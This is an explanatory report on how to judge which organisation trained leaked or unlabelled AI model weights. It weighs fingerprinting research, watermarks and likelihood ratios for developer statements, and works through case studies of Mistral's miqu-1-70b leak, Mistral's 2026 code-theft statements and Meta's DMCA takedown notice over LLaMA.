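# Developer Confirmation and Denial as Evidence of Who Made an AI Model

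## What a developer's statement adds to the evidence in the weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the file that contains them can run the model, alter it or pass it on, and by default they can also change any mark of authorship in the file. Attribution means judging which organisation trained a given set of weights. It becomes a problem when a file has no trustworthy label, or when one company's model is suspiciously similar to another's.

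Outsiders usually begin by comparing the model with others they know, and eventually ask the purported developer, the organisation they suspect of having made it. The organisation can confirm that the weights are its own, or deny either having made them or having derived them from someone else's model. It can give a non-denial, a reply that addresses the allegation without saying whether it is true. It can send a takedown notice, a rights holder's demand that a website remove material, usually under US copyright law. It can also stay silent. A confirmation is not necessarily conclusive, and a denial can still be useful evidence. The value of any response depends on what the files have already shown and on how likely the same organisation would have been to respond that way if the truth were different.

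### How weights lose their author

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which a developer loses control of a model. Private weights may leak because an employee mishandles them or an attacker breaks in. If the developer instead publishes the weights under a licence, someone else may make small changes and republish the result under a new name, ignoring the licence's requirement to give credit or its ban on commercial use. Some developers also deliberately offer a model to the public without saying whose it is. These stealth releases often take place through an online service that lets people question the model but not inspect its weights.

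The labels on public sites give little help. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, held about 2.9 million of them in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders may name the base model, the existing model from which they trained their own, but the site neither requires nor verifies this. An earlier count cited in *modelDNA* found no documented base model for more than 60% of the site's models.

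### What fingerprints can and cannot show

An investigator who has a model's weights file can look for a fingerprint, a measurable pattern in the model's weights or behaviour that can be compared with known models. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained from separate starts end up with weights that do not match, whereas further training of an existing model usually changes its weights only a little. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 0.998 against the original on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool samples a few hundred megabytes of a file and compares the sample with a library of base models. In a test on public models, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs.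 *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that yields a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models had independent random starts. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 models, the test identified all 69 related pairs, even where developers had trained Meta's Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments) of text.

A match of this kind links two files but does not show who did the further training. It also requires a reference copy, which outsiders lack if the true parent never left its developer's servers. Nor does it reveal distillation, the training of a model on another model's outputs without copying its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that reads weights can detect distillation. Methods that compare behaviour or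 internal activity work in more cases but mistake resemblance for descent more easily. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven unrelated models scored from 0.61 to 0.80 on a common measure of internal similarity, although an earlier method had treated only scores below 0.5 as a sign of unrelated models. In *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models that shared a base, though a correction for vocabulary almost closed the gap. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified models from their answers alone about 81% to 90% of the time, depending on the matching method, but the correct model was always among the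 115 candidates, which an investigator of an anonymous model cannot assume. Bin Adil and Aamir describe their own results as "statistical consistency, not proof", and they set their thresholds on the view that a false accusation is worse than a missed match.

### What the developer holds

The purported developer can check its own records instead of inferring the answer from resemblances. Its engineers can compare the disputed file with their checkpoints, the copies of the weights that they saved during and after training, and an exact match with a private checkpoint nearly settles the question for them. Training logs record which weights a run started from, what data was used and when. Access records list the people and customers who could have copied the trained weights. Finding no match is also evidence, provided the search covers abandoned experiments and side projects as well as the models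 the firm sells.

Some tests need the developer's training records. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed one that uses the order in which a developer, Alice, fed in her data, which few commercial developers publish. Language models remember text from late in training better than text from early on, so a model built from Alice's should still assign slightly higher probabilities to texts that came later in her run. Because the order came from a random shuffle, the probabilities from a model with no connection to her run should not follow it, whatever data that model learned from. The researchers tried the test on more than 40 models that others had derived from Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training records. In all but six cases the p-value was at most about one in a hundred million.

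A developer may also have planted evidence in advance. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which rest on similarity and give probabilistic answers, from watermarks, which a developer embeds deliberately and verifies with a secret key. The key may be a set of odd prompts that only the marked model answers with prearranged replies. Xu and colleagues describe a variant that encodes a user's identity in the arrangement of the model's internal parts without changing its outputs. A company that marked each customer's copy differently could tell whose copy had leaked. Further training can weaken watermarks, however, and Liu and colleagues warn of forged marks that support false claims of ownership. A key is therefore stronger evidence if its owner can prove they held it before the dispute.

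In most public statements, the developer announces a conclusion but keeps its records private. Readers then have to judge how far the developer's greater knowledge makes up for its stake in the answer.

### One statement, four questions

"Is this your model?" runs together four questions, and a single reply may answer them differently.

- Who trained the weights?
- Who owns rights in them?
- What did their makers derive them from?
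- How did they get out?

Suppose a company takes an openly published model, trains it further on private data and lends the result to a customer, whose employee leaks it online. The company trained the final weights in the sense that it ran the last stage of training, but another firm did most of the computing. Rights to the model may depend on the original licence and the contract with the customer. The leak of miqu-1-70b in January 2024 had roughly this form, with Mistral as the company and Llama 2 as the base model.

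Weights can provide evidence that one model was derived from another if a reference model is available for comparison. They provide almost no evidence of who owns a model, which depends on law and contracts, and none of how it leaked unless the developer marked individual copies. A takedown notice asserts rights over a model, but the reader has to infer who trained it. A denial can be narrower than it sounds. A developer that says "we did not copy their weights" may still have distilled the other model, and one that says "this is not our product" may have built it as a prototype and discarded it. Investigators should therefore consider separately what each claim in a statement adds to the evidence, because a firm that tells the truth about who made a model may still give a slanted account of how it leaked.

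### Putting a number on a response

The likelihood ratio measures what a piece of evidence adds. It is the probability of the evidence if the attribution is true, divided by its probability if the attribution is false:

likelihood ratio = P(response, if X trained the weights) ÷ P(response, if X did not)

The odds after the response equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the attribution, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

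Suppose an investigator has studied a leaked file and puts the odds that firm X made it at 4 to 1, or 80%. The investigator then estimates how X would respond if it had made the file and if it had not.

| X's response | Probability if X made the file | Probability if X did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards that X made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | 0.3 | 0.003 | 100 | 99.75% |
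| Denies | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | about 62% |
| Stays silent | 0.5 | 0.497 | about 1.006 | about 80% |

A confirmation raises the odds that X is the maker from 4:1 to 400:1. X would confirm only three times in ten if it were the maker, but a firm with no connection to the file would hardly ever claim it. A denial lowers the odds from 4:1 to 1.6:1. X is still more likely than not to be the maker, because on these figures one true maker in five denies it and only half of wrongly suspected firms do. Silence is about equally likely whether or not X is the maker, so it barely changes the odds, though a firm that normally answers such questions would need different figures.

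These results depend heavily on the small probabilities assigned to false statements. If a firm that had not made the file would falsely claim it three times in a hundred instead of three in a thousand, perhaps because the model is impressive and nobody else has come forward, a confirmation would bring the probability to 97.6%. The effect of a denial is even more sensitive to these assumptions. If the investigator had assumed that true makers deny only once in a hundred cases, the same denial would have lowered the probability from 80% to about 7%. Denials can therefore be useful evidence, depending on how often true makers issue them.

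The starting odds matter as much. Suppose the fingerprint match is so close that the odds that X trained the weights are 1,000 to 1 before anyone speaks. With the table's ratio, a denial from X lowers them to 400 to 1, the same odds as after a confirmation in the first example. A confirmation would raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.999%, a change few people would notice. When the files already make it nearly certain who trained the weights, the useful part of a statement is more likely to be about the leak or the rights.

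Multiplying evidence in this way works only if the probabilities in the table take account of what is already public. A firm may find it much harder to issue a denial once researchers have published a close match, so the ratio for a denial made before publication may not hold afterwards. If a spokesperson merely read the researchers' analysis and repeated its conclusion, counting the confirmation as further evidence would count the analysis twice.

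### Five tests of a statement

There are no good statistics on how often AI companies tell the truth about disputed models, so the probabilities have to come from judgement. Five questions guide that judgement: whether the statement harms the speaker, whether it is specific, whether anyone can check it, what the speaker would lose by lying, and whether the speaker knew the facts.

Lawyers have long considered whether a statement is more credible when it harms the speaker. Courts in the United States generally exclude hearsay, a statement from outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, because the speaker was not under oath or cross-examined. One exception is the statement against interest. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, it covers a remark so contrary to the speaker's financial or property interests, or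 so likely to expose the speaker to legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The speaker must also be unavailable to testify. The drafting committee reasoned, in notes included in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), that people do not make damaging statements about themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. The committee wanted to include statements that expose the speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace", but Congress removed that provision because it thought such statements were less reliable. For the same reason, a developer's confirmation may deserve less weight if it risks only embarrassment.

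A different rule covers an opposing party's statement, and people often confuse the two. Rule 801(d)(2) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* lets one side use the other side's words against it, including what its employees said about matters within their jobs. According to the committee's notes, the rule does not require a guarantee of trustworthiness, first-hand knowledge or harm to the speaker at the time. It follows from the adversarial design of a trial, in which parties must answer for what they have said. Park, in *The Rationale of Personal Admissions*, observes that such statements are often reliable because they were against interest, but that the rule does not depend on this. A judge might therefore admit a company's boast about its model as evidence against the company, but admitting the boast would not make it more credible.

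An AI developer's statement is more credible for being against its interest only if those particular words could do it real harm. Admitting to a leak can expose poor security or a broken licence, whereas claiming an admired anonymous model does the developer no harm and may bring in customers. The US Supreme Court considered a statement that mixed damaging and self-serving claims in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted to carrying it and said that it belonged to Williamson. The trial judge let an agent repeat the whole account. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the remarks that are damaging in themselves. It observed that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Harris's admission that he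 knew of the drugs hurt him, but naming a bigger offender might have earned him a shorter sentence. Parts of his first story were also false, as he conceded within hours.

The same division applies to a corporate reply such as "the file is ours, but it is an obsolete test version and a contractor leaked it". The first clause harms the company. The other two protect it, and the awkward admission does not make them more credible. Most denials fail the harm test outright, since an innocent firm and a guilty one both benefit from being believed, so there must be other reasons to believe them.

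A developer's statement is more credible when it is specific. "We take intellectual property seriously" commits a company to nothing. "We trained this model from random starting weights between March and June" would be false if any detail were wrong, and it rules out building on an existing base model as well as copying a file. But detail is persuasive only to the extent that the speaker risked something by giving it, and a liar can invent dates that nobody will ever check, so it matters whether outsiders can test the claim. A developer can release early checkpoints, let an independent examiner read the training logs, or demonstrate a watermark on prompts it committed to before the dispute. Such checks can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

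How much a company risks by lying depends on where it makes the statement and how likely it is to be caught. A false remark on social media may do some damage to its reputation, but the same words can bring criminal penalties in a sworn court filing or lawsuits in a report to investors. Companies with a long future and many customers usually have more to lose than an anonymous uploader, but they may also have more to hide, so size alone is a poor guide to honesty. Even a severe penalty may do little to deter a lie if the only proof is on the company's own servers.

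A sincere statement is useful evidence only if the speaker knows the answer. A chief executive who says "this is our file" after engineers have matched it to a checkpoint is passing on a fact. An executive who says "nobody here used another company's model" is vouching for every team, and perhaps for outside suppliers who produced training data using methods the company never saw. A denial of distillation can therefore be sincere and wrong. It helps to know who checked, which records they examined, and how long they took before the company replied.

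## Mistral confirms the miqu-1-70b leak

In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral took about three days to confirm that an anonymous model on Hugging Face was his company's. His statement was a few sentences long. Outsiders could test some of it but had to take Mistral's word for the rest.

On or about 28 January, according to VentureBeat, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded files under the name miqu-1-70b. The same day someone, possibly the same person, posted a link to them on the anonymous message board 4chan. miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* repository held three versions of one model, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. All three were quantised, meaning that someone had rounded the weights to fewer digits so that the model would run on cheaper computers. At the usual precision, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes.

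Users soon suspected Mistral. The uploader had written that the model used the same prompt format, or layout for a user's instructions, as Mistral's. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The model was also unusually good. Smol AI's newsletter *miqu-1-70b* reported scores of 74 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and 84.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges emotions in dialogue. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most of the users' tests. In some it beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through an online service, and on one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better. Some people who had used both miqu and Mistral Medium found their answers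 similar.

Any of these clues could have been misleading. The uploader chose the name and described the prompt format, so a prankster could have made up both. High scores only narrow the candidates to developers who can reach them. The similar answers might have come from distillation, meaning that somebody had trained Meta's Llama 2 on text from Mistral Medium. An earlier issue of Smol AI's newsletter, *CodeLLama 70B beats GPT4 on HumanEval*, reported a debate over whether miqu was connected to Mistral Medium or was a further-trained version of Llama 2.

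Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, replied on X on 31 January that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". He said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could start working quickly with a few customers. That training had finished on the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first public model, in September 2023.

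Mensch also proposed an edit to the repository's README, the file that holds the model's public description. VentureBeat described it as a comment, but the repository's history shows a proposed edit from the account "arthurmensch", titled "Might consider attribution". The edit adds a little to the evidence, since an impostor on X would have needed a second account in Mensch's name to make it.

Mensch did not ask for the files to be taken down, whereas Meta had sent takedown notices over its own leaked model, LLaMA, the year before. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion thread on the repository, one user cited Mensch's statement as a reason to remove the model. Others objected, including one who wrote that Mistral "seems to not care" and another who promised to upload the files again if they disappeared. All three files were still there about ten months later.

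### The claims in Mensch's statement

| Claim | Had outsiders suspected it? | Could they check it? | Did saying it serve Mistral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral trained the model | Yes, widely | Only indirectly, without Mistral's original | Yes, because users admired the model |
| Mistral retrained it from Llama 2 | Some had | Yes, against Llama 2's public weights | Mostly not, because it showed reliance on Meta |
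| The files were quantised | Yes, from the file names | Yes, by opening them | It made little difference |
| The files were watermarked | Apparently not | No, without the key | Yes, as a warning to other customers |
| A customer's employee leaked them | Some had guessed at a customer | No | Yes, because it put the fault elsewhere |
| The model was old | There is little sign of it | In part | Yes, because it implied that newer models were better |

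Mistral had something to gain by claiming miqu, so its confirmation lacks the extra weight of an admission against interest. It is credible mainly because a lie would have been easy to expose. Mensch said several customers had received the model, and any of them could have compared their copy with the leaked files. If someone else had trained it, they could also have come forward. Mensch was also in a position to know whether the model was Mistral's. His engineers had three days to compare the files with their own checkpoints, and the rounding would not have hidden a match, judging by Bin Adil and Aamir's test on a compressed Mistral 7B.

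The claim about Llama 2 is the best supported of the six because anyone could test it. Llama 2's weights were public, and a user called 152334H had already converted the quantised files back into an ordinary format, so an investigator could compare the two models layer by layer. Heavy retraining would probably not have hidden the relationship, since the test Zhu and colleagues later designed worked on other heavily retrained descendants of Llama 2.

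The admission was also awkward for a company that sold its own models, although Mensch presented it as a story about moving fast. He may have volunteered it partly because outsiders were likely to find out anyway. As in *Williamson*, the admission does not make the rest of the statement more reliable.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, so by Mensch's dates the retraining took at most about ten weeks. Outsiders could test the model's age only roughly, by checking whether its answers included events after September 2023. Such answers would have contradicted Mensch, but their absence would not have proved him right, because Mistral could have trained a newer model on older text. The claim also helped the company. VentureBeat and The Decoder both took his statement as a hint that Mistral would soon have a model on the level of GPT-4.

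Some readers thought Mensch had confirmed more than he did. Smol AI's newsletter ran the headline "Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint" and added that Mensch had confirmed the benchmark results. In the statement as VentureBeat reproduced it, he called miqu an old model but did not say how it was related to Mistral Medium, and he gave no benchmark scores. The link to Mistral Medium may well be right, but it remained the users' inference after his statement.

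### Did Mistral leak the model itself?

Before Mensch's statement, some users had suspected that Mistral was behind the upload. The company was known for releasing models suddenly and without explanation, and it had first released Mixtral as a torrent, a download that users share among themselves. Miqu also brought Mistral a good deal of free publicity. Mensch, its chief executive, later joked about the upload and left the files online.

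There are better reasons to doubt that Mistral leaked the model on purpose. Mistral already gave models away under its own name, so it had little need of an anonymous 4chan account. If it wanted to impress people, it was odd to upload only versions with rounded weights, which usually perform somewhat worse than the original, and to choose a model that revealed Mistral's reliance on Meta. It would also have been giving away something close to a product it was charging for. A customer running the model on its own machines would have had a reason to use smaller files, which fits Mensch's account.

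Mistral tolerated the files afterwards, but this is weak evidence for either version of events. Users were already sharing copies by torrent, so a takedown notice to Hugging Face would have achieved little, regardless of who leaked the files.

Mensch's own statement is even weaker evidence of how the model leaked, because he had reason to blame a customer's employee whether or not one was responsible. If Mistral had staged the leak, admitting it would have embarrassed the company and annoyed the customers who had early access. If a Mistral employee had acted alone, blaming a customer would still have been more comfortable. Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer, which may have been considerate, but it also meant that no particular person or company could contradict him.

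Mensch's statement is strong evidence that Mistral trained miqu but weak evidence of how the model leaked. Suppose users put the odds that Mistral had trained it at 3 to 1, and so detailed a confirmation was 200 times as likely if Mistral had trained it as if it had not. That likelihood ratio of 200 raises the odds to 600 to 1, and the probability from 75% to 99.8%. Now suppose users knew the model was Mistral's, and thought it 90% likely that a customer had leaked it and 10% likely that Mistral had. If Mensch would have blamed a customer with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25, and the 90% rises to about 92%. These numbers are invented, but no reasonable choice would bring the two ratios close together. Falsely claiming someone else's model is risky and rare, but a company with a leak to explain has much the same motive to blame an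 outsider whether or not the outsider did it.

### How Mistral could have proved it

Mensch mentioned a watermark but gave no details. If it was a set of secret prompts with prearranged replies, Mistral could have published some of them. Anyone could then have tried the prompts on miqu and, as controls, on Llama 2 and a few unrelated models. If an unmarked model had a one in a hundred chance of giving the prearranged reply to each prompt, and the prompts were independent, it would get five out of five about once in ten billion trials.

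That calculation assumes Mistral chose the prompts before the leak. Once the files were public, anybody could have searched them for strange prompts with predictable answers and presented the results as a key. To rule this out, Mistral would have needed a hash of the key dated before the leak. A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different string, and nobody can recover the file from the string. A company can therefore publish the hash of a key without revealing the key, and later show that it already had the key when it published the hash.

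Publishing the key would have shown other customers what to look for in their own copies, and they could have trained the mark out. A forger could also have trained the same replies into an unrelated model. Mistral could have reduced these risks by revealing a few prompts and keeping the rest secret, or by showing the whole set only to an independent examiner. If each customer's copy had a different mark, the key might also have supported the claim that a customer leaked the files. But outsiders would still have had to trust Mistral's list of which customer received which mark, and Mistral could have uploaded a customer's copy itself.

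A hash of the model file would have been simpler if Mistral had recorded one publicly, or in its customers' contracts, when it distributed the model in 2023. Anyone could then have computed the leaked file's hash and compared the two. A hash that Mistral first published after the leak would have proved nothing, since everyone who had downloaded the file could compute it. The method also fails if the leaker altered the file. Mensch wrote that the employee had leaked a quantised version, but not whether Mistral or the customer had quantised it. If the customer did, no hash in Mistral's records would have matched.

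Mistral could instead have published the original weights. Outsiders could then have rounded them with the same software and checked whether the result matched the three leaked files. A match would have been good but imperfect evidence, because a forger could start from the leaked files and make up the missing digits. However, only the true digits should make the model better. Checkpoints from partway through the retraining would have been harder to fake, because a forger would have had to invent a plausible path from Llama 2 to miqu. Models that other people built from the leak could not provide such evidence. For example, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* describes a model that wolfram made by interleaving miqu's layers with copies of themselves. Because that model comes from the leaked files, its match to miqu would not be evidence of Mistral's involvement.

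Mistral does not appear to have published a key, an earlier hash or a matching checkpoint. It had little reason to, because nobody else claimed the model and most users already believed Mensch. The lack of proof would have mattered much more if a second company had also claimed miqu.

### Mistral's statements about stolen code in 2026

Mistral responded to two more reports of stolen material in 2026. Both concerned code that the company writes to train models and run its services, not model weights.

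On the night of 11 May, an automated attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud placed malicious versions of Mistral's SDK packages on two public software libraries. Customers install these packages to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The attack spread through TanStack, a popular set of free programming tools. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) acknowledges that the attack involved a developer's device but reports "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May. The advisory lists the affected version numbers, the hashes of several malicious files and commands for finding them, so customers could check the packages themselves instead of relying on Mistral's word.

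At about the same time, a forum account using the name TeamPCP, the hacking group behind the attack, offered about 450 internal Mistral repositories for $25,000 and threatened to release them for free if nobody bought them within a week. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that the post contained no samples or technical proof. The seller's list included names such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025", which suggest code and customer projects. The whole archive was about five gigabytes, a fifth of the size of the smallest miqu file and too small to hold the weights of a large model.

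Mistral then told the security news site BleepingComputer more than it had put in the advisory. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, it admitted that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, which stores a company's code and tracks changes to it, and had contaminated some SDK packages "for a brief period". It denied that the affected data came from its core code repositories, and that the attackers had compromised its hosted services, the user data it manages or its research and testing environments. ForkLog's *A fake OpenAI repository spread an infostealer* (2026) gives a shorter account that agrees with this one. Mistral does not say in either account whether the 450 repositories were genuine, how much the attackers copied or which repositories it regards as core.

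The advisory and the press statement are consistent only if the system that held the code was not part of Mistral's "global infrastructure". Customers who read only the advisory would have learned about the malicious packages but not about the stolen repositories. In September, Mistral AI's *Security advisories* list still had no entry on the theft. The omission is not necessarily concealment, because Mistral uses the list for events that may require customers to act, and the theft of its own code might not.

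On 17 September an advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported the next day that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. According to Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media*, which summarizes later coverage, the company said its investigation had found no evidence of a compromise. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) observed that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May.

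Mistral's denial of a new breach leaves open whether the code is genuine. If the seller was recycling the files from May, the denial could be true even though real Mistral code was on sale. The resemblance does not prove that the files were recycled, because a new intruder would probably have found many of the same repositories. The dates inside the files would be better evidence. Code that Mistral wrote after mid-May would contradict the denial, and a large sample with no code that recent would support it.

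Police had arrested two Australians on 26 August and accused them of being core members of TeamPCP, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). That makes a second attack by the same people somewhat less likely, but anyone who already had the May files could still have resold them. Mistral had closed a €3 billion funding round nine days before the advertisement (Deutscher, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*, 2026). This timing is not much help in judging the denial, because a real breach would have been painful to admit so soon after the round, but a false denial would have been dangerous if the new investors had found out.

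Mistral was much more forthcoming about miqu in 2024 than about an intrusion in May 2026. It said plainly that miqu was its own model and voluntarily explained how it had made it. In 2026 it admitted the intrusion but left open whether the material being offered for sale was real. Miqu was an obsolete model that people admired, so confirming its origin did Mistral little harm. Its candour about miqu is therefore a poor guide to what it would say if somebody leaked the weights of a model it was still selling.

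## Takedown notices: Meta's LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Mistral left the miqu files online, so its claim to the model rested on an informal statement. A firm that wants leaked weights removed usually has to assert its rights in a takedown notice. It makes part of that notice under penalty of perjury, but the sworn part is too narrow to count as testimony about who made the model.

### What the sender swears to

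The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) created the takedown procedure, and the rules are in section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17*. A website that stores files for its users may be liable when they infringe copyright. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, says damages for a single claim can reach $150,000. Section 512 protects such a site from having to pay if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing material after receiving a proper notice. The site may refuse to remove the material, but it then risks losing the protection, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*.

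A notice must contain, in substance:

- the signature of someone with authority to act for the rights holder;
- the identity of the copyrighted work;
- the identity of the material to remove, with enough information to find it;
- contact details for the sender;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use;
- a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner of the right at issue.

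Under the statute, the penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim of authority. The sender need not swear that copyright protects the work, that the owner created it, or that the files at the address are copies of it. Since a company can own rights that it bought or acquired by paying for the work, the sworn statement may be true even if someone else trained the model. The standard wording in GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* goes further than the statute by having senders also swear that the information in the notice is accurate, but senders do not always use it.

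Hardly anyone checks the copyright claim in a takedown notice before the material is removed. The sender does not need to have registered the copyright, although the owner of a US work must register it before suing. Loren (2011) observes that the procedure includes no neutral assessment of the claim and gives websites a reason to comply automatically. GitHub says it does little more than check that a notice meets the formal requirements.

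Under Section 512(f), anyone who knowingly and materially misrepresents in a takedown notice that something is infringing must pay the damages that result when a site relies on the notice. Both the uploader and the real copyright owner can claim these damages. A company that knowingly posed as the owner of a rival's model to have it removed could therefore owe the rival money. The provision does not penalize honest mistakes.

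The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the material was removed by mistake or misidentified. The sender does not have to swear to its own belief about the dispute. After receiving a counter-notice, the site must restore the files in 10 to 14 business days unless the sender has gone to court. The uploader must also give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Few anonymous leakers would do that, so the lack of a counter-notice is poor evidence that the original notice was right. A lawsuit by the sender is much better evidence, since the sender has to prove its ownership against an opponent who can demand its records.

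A notice can also help a company find a leaker. Under section 512(h), a rights holder can send a copy of the notice to a court clerk and obtain an order requiring the website to identify the uploader. This gives a developer a reason to send a notice even when the files have spread too far to recall.

### Meta's notice over LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023 and gave the files only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on 4chan, and copies soon spread by torrent. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson responded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. The spokesperson hinted that people had obtained the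 model improperly, but "tried" left open whether they had succeeded, and the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that the files in circulation were genuine.

On 20 March the company OpSec Online wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf. GitHub (2023) published the letter with people's names removed. It reads like a standard form for films or television, because OpSec complained of "downloading and/or streaming" and warned that nobody could "exhibit" Meta's property without permission. OpSec identified the copyrighted work by the name LLaMA and a link to Meta's blog post announcing the models, and the infringing material by the address of one repository, shawwn/llama-dl. It gave no file names, sizes or hashes, and did not say which of the four models it meant.

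The repository may not have held any weights. In the *Complaint* that opened a class action against Meta, Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023) described it as a tool that helped users download the leaked models. OpSec could still complain about such a tool, because Section 512 also covers links to infringing material. But if the repository held only the tool, a reader of OpSec's letter has to assume that the tool led to the real model files.

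In one sentence the letter switches from "we" to "I". The writer says they had reviewed a "representative number of forks", meaning other users' copies of the repository, and believed that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent. The writer did not say how many they had reviewed. The wording comes from GitHub's own policy, under which GitHub may disable a repository and all its forks if they number more than a hundred and the sender includes that sentence. GitHub disabled 403 repositories in this case. The policy treats the sentence as part of what the sender swears to, but in OpSec's letter the words "under penalty of perjury" apply only to OpSec's authority to act for Meta.

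The letter added almost nothing to the evidence that Meta had trained LLaMA, since Meta had announced the models under its own name. Downloaders did not know whether they had the genuine, unaltered weights, and the letter was only slightly more helpful on that question. OpSec wrote that it had "received information leading us to believe" that GitHub was hosting the content or helping people download it. This wording suggests that OpSec was relying on a report, and OpSec did not mention comparing any files. It could easily have sent the same letter if somebody had altered the weights before sharing them.

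As an illustration, suppose downloaders were already 95% sure that their files were genuine, because the models ran and performed as Meta had described. Suppose also that OpSec would have sent the notice with probability 0.6 if the files were genuine, and 0.3 if someone had tampered with them but kept the name. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the odds from 19:1 to 38:1 and the probability to 97.4%. A researcher with an approved copy could have obtained much stronger evidence by comparing its file hashes with those of the downloaded files.

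If OpSec had put a hash in the letter, the public could have run the same test, and anyone who had downloaded the leak could have confirmed that their copy was authentic. Meta had good reason not to want this. The statute requires a sender to identify the work and help the website find the material, and OpSec could do both without confirming that any particular file was authentic.

Meta still committed itself to more in the letter than in its press statement. A spokesperson can answer a journalist without claiming anything, but to have a file removed on copyright grounds, a company must claim to own the rights or to act for whoever does. That claim made little difference for LLaMA, which everybody knew was Meta's, but it could reveal the developer of an anonymous model. If Mistral had sent GitHub a notice over miqu before Mensch spoke, the notice would have been nearly as informative as his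 confirmation, since a company with no connection to the model would have had little reason to send one. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, so a developer that wants to stay anonymous may prefer to leave the files alone. The absence of a notice is therefore only weak evidence that a suspected developer did not make the model.

The letter also did not explain how the weights got out. Kadrey and two other writers alleged that Meta had not disclosed "what role it had, if any, in the leak". Their complaint also cited the notice as an assertion of copyright, and alleged that Meta had falsely claimed "sole copyright" in models made from their books. OpSec had used looser wording, calling Meta the copyright owner "and/or the owner of exclusive rights". The court dismissed the allegation of a false copyright claim, along with the argument that LLaMA was itself an infringing adaptation of the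 books, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023).

Claiming ownership thus gave Meta's opponents an argument, though an unsuccessful one. But a statement that harms the speaker is more credible only if the speaker expected the harm, and a form letter from an outside agent is little evidence that anyone at Meta had considered that harm.

### If copyright does not protect weights

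It is doubtful whether copyright protects weights at all. US law requires a human author. Developers choose a model's design, training data and many of its settings, but an automatic procedure, not a person, sets the billions of weights. GitHub warns people who send takedown notices that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable. A developer might answer that its choices shape the weights much as a photographer's choices shape a picture that the camera records. Knowing Machines, a research project, reports that the judge in the writers' case against Meta described the LLaMA models as software code, which copyright can protect. But he was deciding whether they were adaptations of the books, and did not have to decide whether Meta owned any rights in the models.

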